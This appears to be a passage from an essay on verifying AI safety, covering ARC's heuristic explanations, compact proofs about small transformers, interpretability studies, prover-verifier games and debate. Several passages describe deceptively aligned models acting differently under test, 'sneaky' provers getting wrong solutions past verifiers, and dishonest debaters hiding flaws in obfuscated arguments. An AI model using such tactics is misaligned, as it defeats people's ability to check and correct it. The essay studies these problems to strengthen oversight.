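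Surprise accounting differs from both methods in what has to be explained. Given the circuit's 256 outputs as data, a statistician using either method would choose the model "always TRUE", which has no adjustable parameters and fits perfectly. In surprise accounting, we can't swap the circuit for a simpler one. We have to explain why this particular arrangement of gates always outputs TRUE, and the model "always TRUE" only restates that fact.

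### Who sets the prices

Specifying the final OR gate took one bit because ANDs and ORs were equally likely. If nine circuits in ten ended in an OR, it would take only 0.15 bits, and if there were four equally common kinds of gate, it would take two. The number of bits for each part depends on which other circuits we think could have been there instead, and we can't determine that from the circuit itself.

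The score also depends on a choice about which features to count. ARC treats it as part of the circuit's basic structure that the eight inputs enter both halves in the same order. If we instead suppose that the order in the lower half was random, there were 40,320 possibilities, so the match adds 15.3 bits and raises the score of the full mirror pattern from 23 to about 38.

Small differences in score therefore mean little. The pattern of NOT gates scores 0.08 bits better than the OR gate alone, and counting even one bit for the idea of comparing the two halves would reverse the order. The full mirror pattern is so far ahead that it would score best under any of these ways of counting bits.

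A similar problem arises with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The length depends on the programming language, but a theorem shows that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes it by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string. That amount could easily exceed a score of 23 bits, but it might be negligible for a network with billions of weights. Surprise accounting has no such theorem, because nobody has specified the language for writing the explanations. ARC itself calls surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details".

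An ARC researcher wrote in a 2026 overview of ARC's work that the best way to convey structure is probably some kind of compression. But the shortest description isn't always the most informative. A random string has no short description, though "it's random" covers everything important about it. A related measure, sophistication, is meant to count only the structure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that defines a set of strings in which the given one is typical.

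AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, illustrates another problem. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the network. That description is very short, but using it would mean repeating the training, and it doesn't show how the finished network chooses a move. The overview suggests adding a series of longer programs that take less and less time to run. It describes many of these ideas as half-baked, and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

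### Rare behaviour

The circuit has only 256 possible inputs, so we could try them all and know that it always outputs TRUE. Nobody can try every input to a large network, so the phenomenon to be explained would have to be its behaviour in a limited number of tests, and that limit can change which explanation scores best.

If we test n of the circuit's inputs and get TRUE each time, the OR gate explanation scores 1 + 0.415n bits, while the full mirror pattern still scores 23 bits. The OR gate has the better (lower) score for up to 53 tests, even though it would lead us to expect FALSE on a quarter of the untested inputs. From 54 tests on, the mirror pattern has the better score, and it proves that the remaining inputs also give TRUE.

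For safety, the most important behaviour may be too rare to affect the score much. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in a million tests. An explanation that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million per input leaves about 1.44 bits of surprise. One that puts it at one in a billion leaves about 0.001. The second describes a model a thousand times safer, but if it takes even two more bits to state, its score is worse. ARC hopes to find explanations by automatically searching for low scores during training, but determining which of the two is right would do almost nothing to improve the score.

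ARC recognizes a broader version of this problem, which it calls capacity allocation. Finding a good explanation for everything a model does will probably be too hard, so the search should concentrate on behaviour that could be catastrophic. That requires a score that rewards an explanation's quality only where it matters for that behaviour, which total surprise over ordinary inputs does not do.

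ARC now focuses more on the matching sampling principle than on surprise accounting. The principle is easier to work with and closer to the practical aim of estimating rare failures. But an explanation could do well on this benchmark simply by including the answer. Surprise accounting would count the bits needed to state that answer against the explanation. ARC instead requires that a single explanation help the algorithm answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for the explanation to list all the answers.

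## The case for requiring proof

A valid proof from true premises guarantees its conclusion, whereas a missed argument can overturn a heuristic estimate. In the square-root example, selective arguments could push the estimate up to 109.5, but nobody could prove that the total is more than 100, because it is 78.

People who want proof also argue that length is no longer an obstacle, since a program can check a proof too long for anyone to read, as one did in 2016 for the 200-terabyte proof that settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. People also don't have to trust the proof's author, which helps if the author is an AI system that might be mistaken or dishonest.

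### How a proof assistant works

Lean is one of several proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. In most programming languages, every piece of data has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the software rejects a program that supplies text where a number is needed. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as data of that type. To check a proof, Lean only has to check that the data has the right type, which is mechanical.

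A Lean proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can have two parts. One is a proof for n = 0, where the sum and n² are both zero. The other is a function that turns any proof for n into a proof for n + 1, using the facts that the next odd number is 2n + 1 and that n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A built-in rule, induction, combines the two parts into a proof for every n. Lean checks that each part has the type the rule requires, without using the picture of pebbles arranged in a square that helps people see why the claim is true.

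People rarely write this data by hand. They use commands that search for the steps, or ask an AI model to write the proof. It is acceptable for these tools to be large and full of bugs, because a small core program, called the kernel, checks everything they produce. A bug outside the kernel may stop a correct proof from going through, but it shouldn't let a false statement pass.

Readers must still trust the kernel, the computer that runs it, and the axioms, which are the statements that Lean accepts without proof. The kernel is short enough for people to inspect, and they can run a second, independent checker on the same proof. Lean's mathematical library normally uses three axioms. Users can add others, and a contradictory one would let them prove anything, so a careful reader has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem.

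The last, the formal statement, is the hardest to get right for an AI system. Mathematicians had a vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to compare with Alpöge's, but the vault's owner has no vetted definition of "the diamond is safe".

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians and philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs long before Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used the computer to show, for each arrangement, that four colours are enough for a map containing it if they are enough for every smaller map, so the smallest exception can't exist. The blog post *the four color theorem* (2009) points out that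 the proof depends on so much computation that no person can check it.

In a 1979 paper, *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether Appel and Haken's proof gave anyone mathematical knowledge. The paper also appears in an anthology he edited, Tymoczko (1986). He argued that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, going through it to see for themselves that it worked, but that nobody could do so here. They believed the part they couldn't survey because a reliable machine had run a program to check it and the check had succeeded, which is closer to the result of an experiment. He concluded that if the four-colour theorem counts as a theorem, then the concept of proof has changed and some mathematical knowledge rests partly on empirical evidence.

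Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius called Simon. Simon's early proofs are brilliant, and other Martians verify them. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a justification.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that reliance on empirical evidence was not new. Someone who adds up a long column of figures by hand also has to believe that they copied the figures and followed the procedure correctly. Participants in the dispute had borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and Secco and Pereira (2017) argue that some of the alleged problems disappear if we apply the distinction in another way.

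Mathematicians later simplified the proof and then formalised it in the proof assistant Coq, between 1997 and 2005 according to Theorem of the Day. The formal version is no easier to survey, but people no longer have to trust programs written specially for this theorem, only a general checker that others use for unrelated mathematics. This also weakens the comparison with Simon, because the Martians had to trust the author, whereas a proof assistant checks the proof even if its author is dishonest.

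Tymoczko's point still holds in a limited form, because the belief that the checker worked properly is empirical. That may matter to a philosopher of mathematics, but someone deciding whether an AI system is safe has to accept larger doubts about sensors, locks and people.

### Proving how accurate a network is

A trained network is a mathematical object, so we can state and prove theorems about it. In his talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, who helps develop the proof assistant Coq, argued for using such proofs to decide whether to trust explanations that AI systems produce automatically.

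Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a very small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. ARC helped fund the work. The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 versions from different random starting weights, which on average gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs.

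A transformer contains a step called attention, which gives each part of the input a share of influence on the output. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times the share of the number just below it. So 40 gets 3.4 times the share of 39, and more than 200,000 times the share of 30. The network then roughly copies whatever received the most attention.

Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the model's weights, and a general argument shows that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues wrote the general arguments on paper, though Gross says they could be put into a proof assistant.

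The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the input multiplies the work by more than 64. Gross estimates in an interview (Filan, 2025, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*) that 20 numbers would take about as much computing as training GPT-4.

A much shorter proof uses the way attention mixes its inputs. Suppose the input is 5, 17, 40, 12. The largest number is 40 and the last, which has a special role in this network, is 12. We can make simpler inputs by keeping these two and filling the other places with copies of a single number from the original, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 or 17, 17, 40, 12. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all of these simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. In what they call the cubic proof,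 the program only has to consider combinations of three numbers, so its running time is proportional to 64 cubed instead of 64 to the fourth power or more.

To run in less than cubic time, the program has to consider parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each, which can make the bound much too low. Suppose one part contributes 10 when the largest number is high and 0 when it is low, while another does the reverse. The total is always 10, but the separate minimums add up to 0. The fix is to calculate the second part's average for each value of the largest number and move that average into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the second always 0, so the bound is 10. In the real proofs, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

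| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. They take this as evidence that a short proof with a tight bound requires a good explanation of the network.

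The cubic proof does not rule out the network failing on about 790,000 inputs, when the true number is about 13,000. Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to prove for safety. When Filan raised this, Gross said the same method could give dangerous inputs more weight or prove a limit on the number of failures, but the bounds might be much worse.

One advantage of these proofs is that the explanation itself needs no trust. In Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a verifier V receives the weights θ and an explanation π, and must satisfy

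V(θ, π) ≤ accuracy(θ)

for every π, whether true or false. If an explanation is wrong, the guarantee may be weak or useless, but it can't be too high. ARC's heuristic estimators offer no such protection.

### From toy networks to language models

The largest-number networks have attention but none of the layers of neurons that perform much of a language model's computation. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to one such layer. Their networks add two numbers and subtract 59 if the sum is 59 or more. The researchers found that the layer in effect estimates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. Calculus gives the exact area, so they could put an upper limit on the error without running the layer on every pair of numbers.

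Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their verifier ran three times faster than brute force, and for 45% of the networks it guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%. In both studies, though, people had to work out by hand how the networks solved a single mathematical task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a way to avoid that manual work. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to break down a model's internal activity into separate features, across many layers at once. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. It bounds the error εₗ at layer l by

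εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + new error at layer l,

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input. If every K were 3, eight layers could magnify an early error 6,561 times. Much of the new error arises because features interact, while the proof calculates their effects one at a time.

The experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within a single layer of neurons but ruled nothing out for the whole model. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions helped. The strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron rose from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's error in reconstructing the model's activity rose by only about 20%. Even so, the paper doesn't claim the method is practical for large models.

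Proofs about larger models so far cover much less. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They asked whether an attention head, one of the components that decide which words to draw on, keeps focusing on the same word when the numbers encoding the input change slightly. Earlier researchers had assigned the same role to two heads in the first layer. At the smallest change tested, Zhang and colleagues could certify one of these heads on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one sentence.

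That distinction is useful, but the typical changes are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the guarantee wouldn't hold if a single word in the prompt were swapped. For deeper layers, the method also estimates one error term by sampling and adds a safety margin. A formula could provide a strict limit, but it would be looser.

*BlockCert* (2025) applies a Lean theorem to TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters. The theorem shows how errors in simplified copies of the model's parts combine into an error for the whole. These errors were measured on particular prompts, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would be as small on others.

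### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

ARC thinks provable guarantees for large networks are fundamentally too difficult to be a workable long-term goal. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. Each interaction adds an error term, which the proof must bound by its worst case.

Suppose a million tiny errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, add up at some point in a network. If their signs are unrelated, the total will typically be around 10. Without a proof that the errors partly cancel, the only safe bound is 10,000. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their toy network. When they simplified four of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. They speculate that there is often no short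 explanation a person could understand of why such errors don't build up.

Mathematicians have good reasons to believe some claims that they cannot prove. Almost everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because there is no apparent reason for any digit to appear more often than the others, but nobody has proved it. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Tripling an odd number and adding one gives an even number. If the result otherwise behaves like a random even number, we can halve it twice on average before it becomes odd. Each round then multiplies the number by roughly 3/4, so it should tend to shrink. This argument is convincing, but a proof would have to rule out every pattern in the steps that could keep a number from reaching 1, and some generalisations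 of the problem are undecidable.

ARC describes an image recognition network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later neuron that also detects curves. It seems reasonable to conclude that the first helps the second. Proving this would require showing that no other neuron cancels the signal. In a heuristic explanation, we assume that none does until someone points one out.

Gabriel Wu tested this approach in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) by writing an estimator for the largest-number task. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates the errors that the proof bounds. It summarises the distribution of each quantity with ten values, and treats quantities as independent where tracking their exact relationship would take too much computation. For a network with an accuracy of 99.990%, it estimated 99.992%. The cubic proof could guarantee an accuracy of only 95.3%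 for networks whose actual accuracy averaged 99.92%.

The two results aren't strictly comparable. Wu's network received ten different numbers, not four that might repeat, and he measured accuracy as the average probability that the network gave to the right answer. The estimator also did worse when he added random noise to the networks' weights, overestimating accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on average. A valid lower bound can't exceed the true accuracy, though it may be far below it.

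### Changing the network, or proving something else

Gross accepts that noise is the main obstacle, but told Filan that he hadn't yet found a fundamental barrier to larger proofs. He suggests, among other things, changing the network to make it easier to prove things about. Further training could suppress noise that serves no purpose, but some noise comes from parts that do useful work elsewhere, so it can't simply be removed.

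For that, he suggests replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they barely interfere with each other. But the obvious way to confirm this for 10,000 directions is to compare about 50 million pairs. If we choose the directions by a known rule, the rule may limit how much they overlap. Nobody has yet demonstrated this in a large model, and it is unclear how much capability the model would lose.

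The compact-proofs researchers have also moved somewhat closer to ARC's approach. Their 2024 paper suggests that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. Gross says the project began as an attempt to obtain proofs and has become more of a way to measure explanations.

Another reply is to prove something about the system's output instead of its weights. If an AI model writes a program, it can also write a proof that the program meets a specification, and a proof assistant can check the proof. It then doesn't matter whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning. This approach already works for some important software written by people. Before his work on neural networks, Gross was on a team that verified encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

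The specification still has to include every requirement that matters. For a program that sorts a list, we might require the output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so we also have to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, applies the idea to actions in the physical world. It calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a checkable guarantee that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The vault's owner could then refuse any plan without a proof that the diamond would stay there.

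But the proof would apply only to the model of the vault. If the model left out the roof, a plan could come with a valid proof and still let a thief in from above. A more detailed model would cover more attacks, but it would make proofs harder to find and be harder for people to check.

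## The case for requiring human understanding

A proof checker can't detect that a model of the vault leaves out the roof, but a person who understood the plan might ask what stops a thief from climbing in. This is one reason to want explanations that people can understand. A more radical reason is that something may count as an explanation only if someone understands it.

### What counts as an explanation

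Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the idea that an explanation answers a "why" question, and that people understand something when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the internal steps that turn its input into its output, and that the researcher's job is to extract it.

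They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match the network's. If sᵢ is what the explanation gives for layer i, and xᵢ is what the network computes there, we want

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i,

for whatever kinds of input we are interested in. Matching the final output is only behavioural faithfulness. For example, one program might add up the first n odd numbers while another squares n. They always give the same answer, but a description of one would be a poor explanation of how the other works.

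Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability must meet four conditions. It must explain the network itself, not the larger product a company builds around it. It must refer to things that exist in the network, even if a convenient fiction would be easier to grasp. It must give a continuous chain of causes, and it must be testable in ways that could prove it wrong.

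None of these four conditions mentions a human reader, and one of ARC's heuristic explanations could perhaps meet them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi bring in people because they think explanations are for helping someone understand, and they regard good explanations as compressions that do this. An exact copy of the network would match it at every layer, but we would learn nothing from it. Requiring an explanation to be shorter than what it explains would rule out the copy, but they point out that a zip file is also compressed and isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. It is hard to require that a compression help someone understand without saying who the reader is.

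ARC could reply that its explanations are meant for an algorithm to read. A heuristic explanation is supposed to help an algorithm estimate how often the network fails, which a zip file of the weights wouldn't do. ARC could even stop using the word "explanation" and still claim that its estimates are reliable. So I think whether the word fits matters less than what people lose if they rely on something they can't read.

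### What people lose if they can't read it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model crudely may need only a rough explanation, but someone who has to guarantee its safety needs a far more precise one and must also decide how to measure precision. ARC accepts part of this, since people would still choose what its algorithm estimates. But choosing well is hard without knowing something about how the system works. For example, the vault's owner could get an accurate estimate of how likely the camera is to show a diamond and still not know whether the diamond is in the vault.

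People sometimes discover that they misunderstood how a model works only by examining its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They expected the model to settle on a rhyme only at the end of the second line, but they found internal activity representing "rabbit" and other candidate words before it had written any of that line. When they suppressed this activity, the probabilities for the final word changed substantially. They could not have learned that Haiku plans ahead from an accurate estimate of how often it writes "rabbit".

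Someone also has to answer for decisions that rest on an AI system's output. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws a comparison with courts, which we ask to explain and support their decisions in written opinions. If the diamond disappears, an owner who relied on an unreadable explanation can report the estimate it produced, but can't say which step was mistaken.

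Good test results may not be enough reason to trust an AI model whose reasoning people can't follow, because a deceptively aligned model might behave differently when it is being tested. People do rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. But they could judge aspirin by its results, because it works the same way in a trial as it does outside one.

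### How much people can explain now

Lindsey and colleagues studied Haiku by training a more readable network to imitate parts of it. The new network has 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers graph which features influence which others and group related features by hand.

In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and that it also takes a more direct route to the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated the California ones. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

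"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), tests the method more systematically, mostly on a smaller model with 18 layers. When the readable features replaced the model's neurons, the most likely next word or word fragment stayed the same for 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones. For any single prompt, corrections can make the outputs match exactly, but the two networks might still work differently.

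They therefore switched features off and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the real model, the results were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. When Haiku picked the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features that respond to the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

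What such experiments prove is also debatable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, "faithfulness", for one kind of explanation. This standard requires the model to have been trained on the altered states that a test puts it in. An ordinary language model is unlikely to meet it, so the model's response to a suppressed feature may partly reflect the unfamiliar state.

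Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a different weakness when they studied five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Researchers often explain how a model does a task by identifying a circuit, a small set of parts responsible for the task, and then check that the model does worse without it. Li and Subramani also checked whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether different tasks use different parts.

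When circuits were made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, a task's shared circuit typically covered 78% or 89% of each example's circuit, depending on the method. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 5.4 or 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. When circuits were made of single neurons, they were specific to their tasks, but the shared circuit covered only about 4% of each example's circuit. The two methods also disagreed so much about which large parts mattered that their circuits for the same task overlapped less than one method's circuits for two different tasks.

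A circuit can pass the usual test and still reveal little about how the model does a particular task. If people had to understand everything important about a large model before relying on it, they couldn't yet rely on any large model. Supporters of the requirement can accept this and conclude that we should wait until we understand the models better.

### Concepts that people may lack

Waiting would help only if people could eventually understand these models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those people understand. People might learn some of the machine's extra concepts with effort or a good translation. Others might be "alien concepts", which affect what the model does but people can never grasp.

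Interpretability depends on there being few important concepts that people cannot understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, this is true only of most important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not specify exactly which systems the principle covers or argue that it is true. If it is false, they think researchers who study interpretability for safety should consider other work.

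ARC hasn't shown that its more pessimistic view is right either. The evidence from Haiku fits both views, since better tools might be enough to explain the unexplained prompts, or explaining them might require concepts that people lack.

### Training models to write reasoning people can check

Another approach is to train the model to write arguments that people can check. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, first showed why this might need special training. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

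They then tried a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earns a reward when the verifier accepts its solutions, which must be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its sneaky role. The next verifier trains on these solutions too, and the game repeats. Ideally, the result is both complete, meaning the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions, and sound, meaning no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted.

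Over several rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, even though the only judge in training was a small model. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two had equal computing power, the verifier didn't become harder to fool.

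The helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their experiments with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. They note that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of its poor result. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

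It is unclear how far the original problem extends beyond these experiments. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found only a weak tendency, among 12 open models, for more accurate models to produce reasoning that was less useful to weaker models.

Even a fully checkable solution may not explain how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues make this distinction, and argue that correctness matters more when the stakes are high. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so the translator could support that answer with an entirely different argument. This may not matter for a maths problem, but both methods train the verifier on problems with known answers, and the vault's owner has none for plans too complicated to judge.

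### Whether understanding is a higher bar

Christiano replies in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion weights, and even an explanation of why it tends to use "happy" and "smile" together might contain as many numbers. A person couldn't understand an explanation that large, but an automated search might still find it.

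He doesn't claim that ARC can avoid the hard parts of interpretability. To explain why a model predicts that a face will appear on camera, for example, an algorithm would still have to find whatever represents the model's belief that a person is there. ARC's standard might be stricter in one respect, because an explanation that seems right to people might not qualify as a formal heuristic argument.

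Christiano also considers the objection that ARC is playing a "shell game" by moving the main difficulty of alignment into the search for explanations. He answers that a formal definition of "explanation" would at least turn the search into a well-defined problem, even if it proved too hard to solve.

A similar worry about trust remains. If nobody reads the explanation, people have to trust the algorithm that turns it into an estimate. Someone must understand why that algorithm deserves trust and whether it estimates the quantity people care about. People can inspect Lean's kernel and know what it is supposed to guarantee. Nobody can yet justify a heuristic estimator in the same way, partly because of the problem of selective arguments.

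Still, understanding one algorithm is a much smaller task than understanding every network it might be applied to, and it doesn't require people to share the networks' concepts. If ARC found an estimator whose reliability people could understand, people would have much less reason to insist on following each explanation. They would still have a reason to look inside the network, because what they found could change which quantities they used the algorithm to estimate.

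## The case for letting people check small parts of an argument

People who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to judge one step of it. Debate is a way to choose that step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in short statements, after which a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system is rewarded for winning, so training should teach it to expose the other's mistakes. Ideally, the dispute narrows to a question the person can settle.

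### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose one AI system, the defender, adds up 1,048,576 payments and reports the total, and another, the challenger, disputes it. The defender must state a total for each half of the list. These two totals must add up to the original, so if the original was wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. The challenger picks a half to dispute, and the defender splits it in the same way. After 20 splits only one payment is left, and a person compares the stated amount with its receipt.

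If the original total is right, the defender can give correct totals at every step, and the receipt will match the final payment. If it is wrong, the challenger can add up each half and follow the error down to a payment that doesn't match its receipt. One receipt can therefore settle a sum that no person has checked. A matching receipt is by itself very little evidence about the other 1,048,575 payments. People can believe the total because a capable opponent tried to find an error and failed.

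*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program while another system reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that uses a library of existing code. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation doesn't match the version in use. A person can check which version is in use without understanding the rest of the program.

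### Interactive proofs

Complexity theorists had already studied how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with far more. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The person hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the person can be confident that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

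Debate uses two provers who disagree. Irving and colleagues showed that if both play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it took.

Theorists proved around 1990 that a single prover is enough for the same class. In their method, the verifier turns the steps of a computation into algebra and tests the result at random points. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, think it implausible that this could work for human judgement, because someone would essentially have to read the code that implements that judgement, whereas in a debate the person only has to answer a question.

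Debate also relies on two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes this as potentially unrealistic and offers a method with a single prover. The method works only in special cases, such as when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements behind it were wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the payments example, the challenger can always work out which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that debaters often can't do this. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and found ways to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as making an ambiguous statement and later picking whichever meaning was convenient. Under the rules they wrote for AI systems, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate,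 which has no access to what was said afterwards.

Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call an obfuscated argument, which has many steps, at least one of them wrong, and a mistake that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors. A dishonest debater argues that it has none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number.

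Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, since the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than running the test. But in the physics debates, they saw no obvious way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaws are. The debater picks claims that sound reasonable, would support their answer, and each have about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. With enough of these claims, an argument for a wrong answer will almost certainly include some false ones, but nobody knows which.

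Random checks are unlikely to find a single mistake in a large argument. Suppose an argument has ten parts, each of which has ten parts, and so on for six levels, and one of the resulting million steps is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the mistake. If the judge misses it, the 100 checks look exactly as they would for a sound argument. For a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 950,000 steps. A dishonest debater can also attack a sound argument by insisting that it has a mistake somewhere.

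The checks would work if the conclusion could be false only when at least a tenth of the steps were wrong. If the conclusion were false, 44 random checks would then find a mistake at least 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust only two kinds of argument: those small enough for us to find a single flaw, and those robust enough to be right unless they have many flaws. These arguments cover far less than PSPACE, roughly the claims whose full argument the AI system could write out with the computing power it has.

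They believe that many important decisions can't be justified in this way. An expert may be right to be 90% confident because of experience and concepts that a layperson lacks. To convince a layperson, the expert would have to replace these with simpler steps, which might make the argument far too long. The argument might also be very different from how the expert reached the conclusion, so a debate could establish an AI system's answer without explaining its reasoning.

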